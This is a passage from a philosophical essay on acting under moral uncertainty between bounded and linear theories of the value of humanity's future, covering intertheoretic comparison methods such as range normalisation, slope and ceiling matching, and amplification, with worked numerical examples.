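# Moral uncertainty between bounded and linear theories of value

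## Bounded and linear value, and being unsure between them

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do but not how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now. People can also be unsure how to value humanity's long-run future. On a linear view, value rises in proportion to the resources that go to their best use, so a civilisation twice the size and equally well run is twice as good. On a bounded view, total value cannot rise above some fixed ceiling. Someone who finds both views believable needs a way to decide what to do, and philosophers have proposed several, which lead to very different results.

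*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a choice on which the two views give opposite answers. One option is a guaranteed common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people at any time, free and wonderfully happy, living in peace on an Earth with its nature restored, and not much beyond our solar system. The other is a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, which could fill every galaxy humanity can reach, and extinction otherwise. On a linear view the gamble is far better, because the near-best future could be so much larger than one solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this looks fanatical, meaning that it ranks a tiny enough chance of vast enough value above any certain, modest good. On a bounded view with a low ceiling, the gamble is a terrible idea because the utopia already has most of the value possible.

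### Value as a break-even chance

"Far better" needs a meaning here, and the usual one comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who measured value through gambles. Take a best feasible future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and give it value 1. Give extinction value 0. For any other future F, look for the chance p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. That p is the value of F. With B for the best feasible future and E for extinction, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays, writes the rule as

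(pB, (1 − p)E) ~ F if and only if v(F) = p,

where the sign ~ means "is equally good as". For a common-sense utopia, this p is the break-even chance.

The method works only if the ranking of prospects (lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities) meets four conditions. Any two prospects must be comparable. The ranking must not be circular. No outcome may be so good or so bad that no odds could balance it against the others. Mixing a third prospect into each of two others, at the same odds, must not change their order. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) covers the proof that any preferences with properties of this kind can be represented by a numerical function, and Moorhouse and MacAskill extend this result from one person's preferences to an impartial ranking of how good futures are. They rightly call the first condition a very substantive assumption, since many reasonable people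 think some futures can't be compared.

The function is not unique. If v represents a view, so does m·v + a, for any positive m and any a. The break-even chance makes the reason plain:

p = [v(F) − v(E)] / [v(B) − v(E)].

The constant a cancels inside each difference, and the multiplier m cancels between the numerator and denominator. So the 1 and the 0 are conventions, like the zero of the Celsius scale. The view does fix every ratio between differences in value, and therefore every ranking of gambles. But it has no unit of its own, which matters a great deal when a second view is added.

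This definition concerns which prospect is better and leaves open which one a person may choose. MacAskill points out in a footnote that someone could hold a linear view of value and also a prohibition on taking fanatical gambles. The definition also doesn't separate attitudes to risk from value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that a total utilitarian, who measures goodness by total welfare, could consistently use any increasing function of that total when ranking gambles. A ceiling in v might therefore reflect either a limit on how good things can get or caution about long shots.

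### The two views as formulas

Let x be the amount of resources that humanity puts to their best use, and let s be the saturation scale, the amount at which a bounded view's value begins to level off. Then a simple version of each view is

bounded: b(x) = 1 − exp(−x/s)

linear: ℓ(x) = x/s.

The bounded value is 0.63 at x = s and 0.95 at 3s, and by 10s it is within one part in ten thousand of its ceiling. When x is much smaller than s, the two curves nearly coincide. At a hundredth of s, the linear value is 0.01 and the bounded value is 0.00995. Many other curves that rise and flatten could also represent the bounded view.

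How far apart the views end up depends on the reach ratio R, the resources humanity could ever use divided by s. R = 10²⁰ is a placeholder here, since the evidence on both quantities is thin and contested. If a common-sense utopia uses 1.6s, its bounded value is 1 − exp(−1.6), or about 0.8, the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use for bounded views in an illustrative table.

| Future | Resources | Bounded value | Linear value, as x/s | Linear value, with best feasible future = 1 |
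|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common-sense utopia | 1.6s | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Best feasible future | 10²⁰ s | 1 | 10²⁰ | 1 |

The break-even chance of a common-sense utopia is thus 0.8 on the bounded view and 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ on the linear one. If the opening gamble offered a best feasible future instead of the near-best one, it would be worth 0.00001 on either view. On the bounded view, the guarantee is 80,000 times as good as this gamble, while on the linear view the gamble is about 600 trillion times as good as the guarantee.

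The bounded formula implicitly assumes that x counts only what humanity does. The ceiling could instead apply to the value of the whole universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a ceiling would give the same recommendations as a linear view in practice, because the universe is very probably enormous and full of other civilisations. Humanity's share of its value would then be tiny, and any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a tiny stretch. To give different recommendations from a linear view, a bounded view has to cap humanity's contribution at a fairly low level. The formula also leaves out suffering and other bads, which complicate bounded views considerably.

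### Acting on credence in both

A person who is unsure between the two views has credence c (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) in the linear view and 1 − c in the bounded one. The best-known rule for such a person is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option, expressed as a number. For each option, she multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results, then picks the option with the highest total. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) gives the fullest defence of this rule.

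MacAskill and Ord also apply this approach to an ordinary decision. Someone in a rich country can spend $3,400 on herself or give it to a charity that, for about that sum, does as much good as saving a child's life. She has some credence in the philosopher Peter Singer's view that keeping the money is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. The rest of her credence is in the view that she has no duty to give and a mild reason, of strength 1 unit, to enjoy her money. MacAskill and Ord judge that, by common sense, it would be wrong to refuse to spend $3,400 even to avert a one-in-ten chance of the child drowning. So if Singer is right, the reason to give has a strength of at least 10 units. At 10 units, if her credence in Singer's view is q, the reason to give is stronger in expectation when 10q > 1 − q, that is, when q is above 1/11, which MacAskill and Ord round to 10%. They don't have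 the same intuition about a one-in-a-hundred chance. If they did, the ratio would be 100 and the threshold credence about 1%.

MacAskill and Ord's main argument for treating moral theories like the outcomes of a lottery is an analogy with factual uncertainty. Expected utility is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and the rule is the same for biology as for the weather. It would be arbitrary if moral propositions alone called for a different one. We can assign probabilities to moral claims even though moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but a person who has not worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the digit is 7.

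In their other case, which is better, Sophie is sure that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience (a fact) or about which traits make something a person (a moral question). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it might be worth her while to spend a lot finding out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

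MacAskill and Ord would replace expected utility with a more risk-averse rule for moral uncertainty if that rule turned out to be correct for uncertainty about facts. They regard the problem of tiny chances of vast value as unsolved for uncertainty about facts, and they expect one solution to work for both kinds of uncertainty.

Some philosophers deny that people should adjust their actions to their moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brian Weatherson's objection that doing so shows a fetish for rightness itself, in place of concern for the people and animals that matter. Elizabeth Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it does not. On both accounts, a person should act on the true moral theory whatever she believes about it. This is hard to do for someone who cannot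 tell whether value is bounded.

Others accept the question and want a simpler answer, such as acting on whichever theory has the most credence. But the verdict then depends on how theories are counted. MacAskill and Ord imagine someone with 40% credence in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten and 60% in utilitarianism, which permits it. She then notices that her utilitarianism is really two slightly different theories, with 30% credence in each. Her favourite theory is now the one that forbids the killing, though her beliefs about the case haven't changed. This problem is especially serious for bounded views. If someone has 60% credence in theories on which value has a ceiling, spread evenly over a hundred possible saturation scales, each gets only 0.6%, and the linear view becomes her favourite with 40%.

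She might instead choose the option most likely to be right. That avoids the counting problem, but MacAskill and Ord show that it can lead someone through a series of swaps to an option that is worse than the one she started with on every theory she has any credence in. The rule also ignores how much is at stake. In another of their cases, a doctor has one vial of medicine for a dying woman and a dying chimpanzee, and is evenly split on whether the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing or for as much as a human's. Giving all the medicine to the woman produces 50 units of welfare for her, giving it all to the chimpanzee produces 100 for the chimpanzee, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Splitting is certain to be wrong, because it falls slightly short of the best option on either view. But its expected value is 73.5, against 50 for each of the others, and it looks like the only decent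 choice.

### Why the units have to match first

The doctor's sum works because both theories count the same thing, welfare, and differ only over whose welfare matters. The bet on π works because it pays in dollars whichever digit turns up. Bounded and linear views of the future come with no such common scale, that is, no shared unit in which to compare their differences in value. Let k be the exchange rate, the number of units of bounded value that equal one unit of linear value. The mixture is then

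(1 − c)·b(x) + c·k·ℓ(x),

and there is no computing it without a figure for k.

Suppose someone has only 1% credence in the linear view and must choose between the guaranteed utopia and the 0.001% gamble. If she sets k = 1, so that the first small amounts of good count equally on both views, the utopia scores 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.6, or about 0.81. The gamble scores about 10¹³, nearly all of it from the linear view, which she thinks is 99% likely to be false. If she instead sets k = 10⁻²⁰, so that a best feasible future is worth 1 on both views, the utopia scores 0.79 and the gamble 0.00001. Only k differs between the two calculations. Her credences are the same, and so is each view's ranking of every gamble, because multiplying a view's values by a positive constant doesn't change that ranking.

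MacAskill and Ord accept that their rule doesn't apply where such comparisons make no sense, but they think some comparisons are easy. For example, Singer's view differs from common-sense morality only on giving to the distant poor, so everything else the two share can set a common scale. It is much less clear whether a bounded and a linear view share enough for that. Setting k = 1 is tempting because the two views nearly agree about small amounts of good, but that agreement could come only from writing both formulas with the same s.

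### Fussy and easygoing views

How demanding a view is about the future depends on how much it takes to reach what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a mostly-great future, one with at least half the value of a best feasible future. A future's value is its break-even chance, meaning the probability at which a gamble between a best feasible future and extinction is exactly as good as getting that future for certain. If a common-sense utopia has a value above 0.5, it is mostly-great, and a guarantee of it is better than a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction. If its value is below 0.5, the coin flip is better.

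In the running example, a civilisation reaches that line at 0.69s on the bounded view, less than half of what the utopia uses, and at 5 × 10¹⁹ s on the linear view, half of everything humanity could ever have. Waste also matters less on the bounded view. A civilisation that gets only a thousandth of the possible good out of its resources still becomes mostly-great by using 690s of them. On the linear view, a civilisation that controlled everything and got 49% of the possible good out of it would fall short.

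Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if many futures count as mostly-great on it, and fussy if few do. On their test, a view is fussy if mostly-great futures have a total probability of less than about 1%, given that humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it is. One future can't show whether a view is fussy, but the common-sense utopia is a useful case to check, because many people would think its abundance, freedom and peace are enough for a mostly-great future. The bounded view in the example counts it as mostly-great and the linear view does not. The person with 1% credence in the linear view gets a break-even chance of 0.79 if she matches the two views at the best feasible future, and of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ if she matches them at small amounts of good.

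## 2000: Giving every theory the same range of value

Ted Lockhart proposed one way to set the exchange rate in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), the first modern book on the subject. According to Weatherson's review, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, the book starts from the rule that people should do whatever they are most confident is permissible. In Weatherson's example, someone who is sure that eating tofu is permissible but less sure about steak should eat the tofu. For cases where rightness comes in degrees, Lockhart amends the rule to maximising expected moral rightness, which is the same as maximising expected choiceworthiness.

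That rule needs a common scale, and Lockhart's answer is the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any choice, the best available option counts as equally right on every theory, and so does the worst. (If a theory ranks all the options level, they all count as maximally right on it.) If v is a theory's choiceworthiness function, the rescaled value of an option A is

n(A) = [v(A) − v(worst)] / [v(best) − v(worst)],

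so the best option gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest keep their relative positions in between. The general name for this is range normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with two theories that a person finds equally likely.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 2, rescaled to run from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

If she uses the original numbers, C wins with an average of 50 against 49.5 for B and 5 for A, but only because theory 2 happens to be on a larger scale. After rescaling, B wins with an average of 9 against 5 for each of the others, because it is nearly as good as the best option on both theories.

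Economists already knew this method as the zero-one rule. A person's utility function shares no unit with anyone else's, so the rule gives each person's worst alternative 0 and best alternative 1. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen doubted that this was especially fair, since one could just as well set the worst alternative at 0 and the sum of a person's utilities over all alternatives at 1. Lockhart defended his own version as "a principle of fair competition among moral theories" and compared it to counting every vote equally however strongly the voters feel.

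Giving every theory the same range is attractive to someone unsure whether to accept a bounded or a linear view. Every rescaled value lies between 0 and 1, so a theory with credence c can't shift the comparison between two options by more than c. The linear view can reverse the bounded view's ranking of two options only if their values on the bounded view differ by less than c/(1 − c) of its range, where c is the credence in the linear view. With 1% credence in the linear view, that limit is about 1% of the range, however many galaxies the choice affects.

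### The range within one choice

Lockhart applied his principle separately to each choice, which is the narrow version in Sen's terminology. The broad version, which fixes the scale once for all choices, is very different.

When there are only two options, the narrow version gives 1 to whichever option each theory ranks higher and 0 to the other, so it always favors the option backed by more total credence. Suppose someone has credence 0.51 in the bounded view and 0.49 in the linear view, and must choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 79% chance of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. On the bounded view, the utopia is only slightly better, with a value of 0.80 against 0.79 for the gamble. On the linear view, the gamble is about 5 × 10¹⁹ times as good as the utopia. The narrow version still requires her to choose the utopia. Sepielli (2006), in *Review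 of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, made an early objection of this kind, that the principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts of rightness at stake.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse the advice. Suppose credence in the linear view is 0.45 and the gamble's chance of success is lowered to 60%.

| Option | Bounded value | Linear value | Score with two options | Score with three options |
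|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed utopia | 0.8 | about 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 60% gamble | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Certain extinction | 0 | 0 | not available | 0 |

When the utopia and the gamble are the only options, the utopia wins. Adding certain extinction as a third option widens the bounded view's range, which now runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The gap between the utopia and the gamble is then only a quarter of that range, so the gamble wins, even though neither of them has changed.

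The advice can also be cyclic. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove this for every method that rescales within a single choice. In their example, one theory, with credence 0.4, ranks C above B above A. A second, with credence 0.3, ranks A above C above B, and a third, also with credence 0.3, ranks B above A above C. The theories that favour B over A have a combined credence of 0.7, those that favour C over B have 0.7, and those that favour A over C have 0.6. Under these methods, a person should therefore pick B over A, C over B and A over C.

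Sepielli's *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013) raised a more damaging objection. According to Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, the principle compares the same two theories at different rates in different choices, so it can require a person to knowingly take a course of action that is worse than an available alternative on every theory she finds at all credible.

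Suppose someone splits her credence evenly between theories X and Y. She can leave things alone, accept a change that is worse by 2 on X and better by 1 on Y, or take an option that is worse by 10 on X and makes no difference on Y. The options span a range of 10 on X and 1 on Y. When each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the change scores 0.8 on X and 1 on Y, for an average of 0.9, while leaving things alone scores 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. She accepts the change. Her next choice is the same with X and Y swapped, so she accepts a change that is better by 1 on X and worse by 2 on Y. If value adds up across the two choices, the result is worse by 1 on both theories than if she had left things alone twice.

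### The range over all feasible futures

All of these problems come from resetting the scale for each choice. With a single exchange rate, an option's weighted sum is the same in every choice, so a third option can't change how two others rank and the advice can't go in circles. Sepielli considered, without endorsing it, a version that equalises the best and worst conceivable outcomes across theories. Tarsney points out that this doesn't work for theories without a maximum or minimum. The linear view has no maximum, because every conceivable future has a better one.

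The version that remains equalises the range over feasible futures. The running example contains no suffering, so extinction is the worst outcome and the range runs from extinction at 0 to the best feasible future at 1. This fixes the exchange rate at k = 10⁻²⁰, and the value of a common-sense utopia is

(1 − c) × 0.8 + c × 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰,

which is 0.8(1 − c) for all practical purposes. At equal credence, the break-even chance is 0.40, and the utopia is mostly-great only while c is below 0.375. A more generous bounded view wouldn't help much. If the utopia had the full value of 1 on the bounded view, it would still stop being mostly-great once c passed 0.5.

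So someone with fairly modest credence in the linear view has a demanding standard for a good future, but she doesn't take long shots. The 0.001% gamble on a best feasible future beats the utopia only if she is more than 99.99875% sure of the linear view.

The result also depends on how far down the range goes. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who splits her credence equally between an unbounded view, a view bounded above and below, and a view bounded only above. The utopia has value 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others. If she matches the three views at extinction and the best feasible future, the average is about 0.53, and the utopia just counts as mostly-great. But the worst feasible future has value −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the view bounded only above. If she instead scales the views to have the same range from worst to best, their original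 ranges are 2, 2 and 10,001, so the view bounded only above has almost no influence on choices between good futures. The break-even chance then falls to about 0.40, even though her opinions about good futures haven't changed.

### Is the range the right thing to equalise?

Sepielli's other main complaint is that the principle is arbitrary. He asks why it should equalise the distance between the best and worst options instead of the distance between the best and the average. MacAskill and colleagues agree that Lockhart gave no good reason. They also accept Sepielli's point that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. If there is a fact about how two theories compare, and one has less at stake, a person's comparison of them should reflect that.

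However, there is a reason to use the range. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on any choice, so one can measure a theory's influence by the distance from its values to the nearest set that gives every option the same value. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that if this distance is the largest gap at any single option, theories have equal influence when they have equal ranges. The nearest such set gives every option the value halfway between the best and worst, so the largest gap is always half the range. Other measures of distance lead to other rules, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer one that equalises variance. Conveniently, listing the same option twice does not change the range.

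Their main case against it involves theories that sort nearly everything into two categories. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose limits are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, lying is about as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. So she must tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

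The bounded view in the running example has a similar shape. It gives every future above 5s a value above 0.99, so nearly all of its range lies between 0 and 5s. The linear view spreads the same range evenly over 10²⁰ s. Going from 1s to 2s is worth 0.23 on the bounded view and 10⁻²⁰ on the linear one. Range normalisation stops the linear view from dominating choices about the far future, but it lets the bounded view dominate every choice on the scale of a solar system or even a galaxy.

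### News from cosmology

Moorhouse and MacAskill objected in 2025 that the size of this effect depends on how much of the universe humanity could affect. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that this part of the universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under range normalisation, the exchange rate is k = 1/R, where R is the reach ratio. If R grows a billionfold, the linear view's weight in any choice of known size falls by the same factor. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd, because learning that the universe is bigger shouldn't make unbounded views irrelevant.

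Suppose someone believes that R is 100 and has equal credence in the two views. She must choose between a guaranteed civilisation of size 5s and a 90% chance of one of size 60s, with extinction otherwise. She then learns that R is 10¹¹.

| | Guaranteed 5s | 90% chance of 60s |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded value | 0.993 | 0.900 |
| Linear value if R = 100 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Mixture before the news | 0.52 | 0.72 |
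| Linear value if R = 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mixture after the news | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The news reverses her choice, though it has nothing to do with either option. Before it, she preferred the gamble if her credence in the linear view was above about 0.16. Afterwards, she prefers it only if her credence that the linear view is false is below about one in 190 million.

Whether a defender can accept this depends on what the rescaling is for. If it is meant to describe how the two theories really compare, the objection succeeds, because how much a happy life matters on one theory relative to another can't depend on what astronomers find. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that such a rule could also be a way to reach a decision when theories have no true exchange rate, or when the true one would give too much influence to theories with enormous stakes. MacAskill and colleagues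 read Lockhart's principle this way, as a procedure for theories that can't be compared.

On that reading the defender has a decent reply. Each theory gets a fixed amount of influence to spread over everything that might be at stake. After the news, much larger futures are at stake, and the linear view still has its full weight of c in choices about those. A supporter of the linear view who had to ration her influence would want to use it there. The reply is much weaker for someone whose decisions only ever concern amounts like 5s and 60s, because she gets nothing in return for what she loses.

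The procedure is also very sensitive to small changes in evidence, because it defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.005% chance that humanity could reach a universe a billion times larger than expected and use it superbly. That chance is too small to affect her best feasible future. If she raises it to 0.02%, her best feasible future becomes about a billion times larger, and the linear view's weight in ordinary choices falls by that factor. Such a large shift is hard to accept, even in a voting procedure.

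A better defence is to fix the scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend setting it by a person's fundamental prior, meaning her credences before any evidence. They worry that if the scale could move, people would choose one option while knowing they will later wish they had chosen another. With a fixed scale, the discoveries of the 1920s would not have moved it. But the prior has to cover every possible size of universe. If it gives a chance of 1/2 to R = 2, 1/4 to R = 4, 1/8 to R = 8 and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected range of the linear view, and the total is infinite. The linear view would then have no weight in any choice of finite size, even before any evidence about the size of the universe. A prior that gives less credence to huge universes avoids this, but the exchange rate then depends on how quickly those credences shrink, and by definition no evidence can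 settle that.

The defender could also fix the scale at an amount of known size, for example by treating the step from nothing to 1s as equally valuable on both views. Astronomy would then not affect k. But this is no longer range normalisation, and it makes k about 0.63, which is close enough to 1 that 1% credence in the linear view is again enough to determine nearly every choice about the far future.

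## 2006 to 2025: Can a bounded and a linear theory share one scale?

Lockhart's principle sets the exchange rate by rule. Other philosophers have looked for a true rate, which a person could get wrong just as she could get the number of kilometres in a mile wrong. MacAskill and colleagues sort these proposals into two groups. Common ground accounts compare two theories through something they share. Universal scale accounts place the choiceworthiness of every option on a single scale that doesn't depend on any one theory. Sceptics think there is no true rate.

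### Looking for a shared difference

Jacob Ross offered a common ground account in 2006. As Jennifer Carr describes it in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, he finds two possibilities whose difference in value isn't in dispute between the theories and uses that difference as the shared unit.

Some pairs of theories are easy to put on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare with one that counts the welfare of all sentient creatures. If an animal's life is worth half a human's, a world of 100 humans and 800 other animals has a value of 100 on the humans-only theory and 500 on the other. A human life is worth the same on both theories, which gives them a common scale, and more is at stake on the theory that includes animals.

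Slope matching assumes that saving one life counts the same on bounded and linear views, which seems natural because their curves nearly coincide for small gains. This makes k equal to 1. Ceiling matching instead assumes that the views agree on the value of humanity doing as well as it feasibly can, and differ only over how early most of that value arrives. This makes k equal to 1/R.

In 2009 Andrew Sepielli proposed a formal test of agreement between two theories, with value functions v₁ and v₂, about three options A, B and C.

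If [v₁(A) − v₁(B)] / [v₁(B) − v₁(C)] = [v₂(A) − v₂(B)] / [v₂(B) − v₂(C)],

then v₁(A) − v₁(B) = v₂(A) − v₂(B).

If the ratio of the step from C to B to the step from B to A is the same on both theories, then each step is the same size on both.

MacAskill and colleagues show that the test gives inconsistent exchange rates between theories. They compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. In their example, the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length in years. Suppose two 16-year-olds would live to 25 if saved. On both theories, saving the second adds as much value as saving the first. Each rescue adds 9 units on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 unit on prioritarianism, so the test makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian ones. If the two people are instead 64 and would live to 81, each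 rescue adds 17 units on utilitarianism and √81 − √64 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 17 utilitarian ones. Sepielli later withdrew the proposal because of this objection.

Bounded and linear views fail the test in the same way. Take any future F and compare extinction, an even chance of F (with extinction otherwise) and a guarantee of F. On both views, the step from extinction to the even chance is the same size as the step from the even chance to the guarantee. The test therefore makes F equally valuable on both views. But it does this for every F at once, and each F gives a different exchange rate:

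k = (1 − exp(−r)) / r, where r is the size of F divided by s.

The table shows a few of these rates, with the placeholder R = 10²⁰ from the running example. In it, one galaxy counts as 5 × 10⁹ s, based on Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate that humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies.

| Future with the same value on both views | k | Linear value of a best feasible future (bounded value 1) | Linear value of a common-sense utopia (bounded value 0.8) |
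|---|---|---|---|
| A very small gain, such as one life saved | 1 | 10²⁰ | 1.6 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.5 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.8 |
| One galaxy, put to its best use | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Best feasible future | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |

With slope matching, the stakes in a best feasible future are R times as large on the linear view as on the bounded view. With ceiling matching, which here has the same effect as range normalisation over feasible futures, saving a planet is worth almost nothing on the linear view.

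The slopes and the ceilings can't both be matched. Matching the slopes requires k = 1 and matching the ceilings requires kR = 1, so R would have to be 1, which would leave the bounded view no room to level off. This doesn't depend on the exponential formula. A straight line that starts at extinction can meet a curve that rises and flattens at only one further point, and choosing k means choosing that point.

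### What explains the ceiling

MacAskill and colleagues point out that Ross and Sepielli never explained what it is for two theories to share a difference in value. One answer comes from Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), which argues that the method for comparing theories should come from their content, including the deeper claims that justify or explain their values. In Tarsney's 2018 version, as Carr summarises it, we match theories at the sources of value they share. If pleasure has value on two theories and beauty has value on only one, we put the theories on one scale by matching the value they give to pleasure.

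For this pair, the answer would then depend on the reason for the bound. Someone might believe in a bound because she thinks good lives eventually repeat one another, so that the trillionth life adds nothing new. That reason applies only to late lives. The first lives are valuable for the same reasons as on the linear view, so slope matching looks right.

Alternatively, she might think value depends on how much of its potential humanity fulfils. Fulfilled potential is then the natural unit, which favours ceiling matching. But that ceiling would rise with the resources within reach. If value levelled off at a tenth of everything humanity could use, R would be 10, and slope and ceiling matching would give rates that differ only tenfold. So the explanation that best supports ceiling matching doesn't fit a bounded view that levels off near the size of one solar system, the kind that makes the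 choice of k so important.

### The person's own judgements

Stefan Riedener, in work published from 2019 to 2021, starts from an uncertain person's ranking of options in light of all her moral doubts. If her ranking meets conditions like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and respects any comparison on which all her theories agree, then it can be represented by a credence-weighted sum of the theories' values. The exchange rate between theories is whatever makes the sum reproduce her ranking, so it doesn't have to come from the theories themselves.

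Suppose someone with equal credence in the two views applies this method and is indifferent between a guaranteed civilisation of size 1s and an even chance of one of size 3s, with extinction otherwise. The guarantee is better by 0.157 on the bounded view and the gamble is better by 0.5 on the linear view, so her k is 0.157/0.5, or about 0.31. If she is also indifferent between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of a best feasible future, her k is 0.8/10¹⁵, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. The first rate is about 400 trillion times the second. Both judgements are quite natural, but she can't keep both, and the method gives her no way to choose which to revise. If she firmly rejects the 0.001% gamble, as many people would, her k has to be even lower than 8 × 10⁻¹⁶.

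Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, goes further in this direction. He separates two obstacles to comparing theories. The Reference Problem is that two theories may measure different kinds of thing, such as welfare and rights. The Scale Problem is that even theories that measure the same thing may have no shared unit. The Scale Problem is the main one for bounded and linear views, since both can be views about the same goods. Makins replaces the value a theory assigns to an option with how much the person wants that option, supposing that the theory is true. The quantity to maximise is

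ED(A) = Σ P(T) · d(A | T),

where P(T) is her credence in theory T and d(A | T) is the strength of her desire for A on that supposition.

Makins thinks this also stops high-stakes theories from dominating. If a person imagines that the linear view is true and finds that she wants a best feasible future only ten times as much as a common-sense utopia, the calculation uses a ratio of 10. She may be less moved by morality than the linear view requires, but Makins argues that instrumental rationality, meaning the effective pursuit of one's own ends, doesn't require any particular degree of moral motivation.

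Makins considers an objection from the philosopher Richard Bradley, who thinks it makes no sense to compare a desire held under one supposition with a desire held under another. Makins replies that people easily make such comparisons with beliefs. They can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive skin test. This reply seems fair, but his proposal gives little guidance to someone who wants to know how strongly she *should* care about distant galaxies if the linear view is true. If she is fully conscientious, her desires on that supposition will rise in proportion to resources, and the linear view can dominate again.

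### Theories that differ only in how much is at stake

On a universal scale account, the value of k is a fact that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Carr reports that MacAskill compared choiceworthiness with electric charge. The choice between measuring charge in coulombs or faradays is arbitrary, but one object can have more charge than another whichever unit is used. If choiceworthiness is like this, two theories could rank every gamble the same way and still differ in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues call the higher-stakes theory an amplified version of the other.

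In their example, Sophie thinks her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers, and then comes to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She could decide that family ties never added any value, or that she has a kind of kinship with everyone, so that strangers have the extra value she used to see only in her family. Her new theory gives the same ranking of options either way, but more is at stake if she came to it through kinship. It would also be fitting for her to feel disappointed if her family has lost its special value, but newly connected to strangers if they have gained it.

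Someone who gives up the linear view for the bounded one can also do it in two ways. She may conclude that distant galaxies were never worth as much as she had thought, which corresponds to slope matching. Or she may conclude that a single solar system of happy people already contains nearly all the value she had seen in billions of galaxies, which corresponds to ceiling matching. The first change is much easier to understand. If a second galaxy would add nothing, she has a reason to care less about that galaxy, but it is hard to see why she would have a reason to care 10²⁰ times as much about a child next door.

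Another of their examples supports this. Meursault reads nihilist books and stops believing in the value of art, then of other people, then of his own happiness. It seems reasonable for him to think that the total amount of value shrinks with each loss. If every theory had the same range, however, the total would stay constant until the last step and then fall to zero. Ceiling matching has the same odd result for someone whose saturation scale s keeps shrinking. The best feasible future is worth 1 to her whether value levels off at a galaxy, a planet or a village, then nothing when s reaches zero. With slope matching, its value falls smoothly as s does.

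This is a good argument that slope matching is reasonable, though it doesn't rule out ceiling matching. MacAskill and colleagues claim only that a person can reasonably believe in a particular degree of amplification. They suggest spreading credence over several versions of a theory, with very little on extreme ones, such as a version of prioritarianism under which an extra year of healthy life in a rich country matters a million times as much as it does under utilitarianism. For bounded views, this means putting some credence in each of several exchange rates, which creates a new difficulty.

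### The two-envelopes problem

In the classic puzzle, a person holds one of two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain double her amount or half of it, which averages to 1.25 times what she has. So she should switch, and by the same reasoning she should then switch back.

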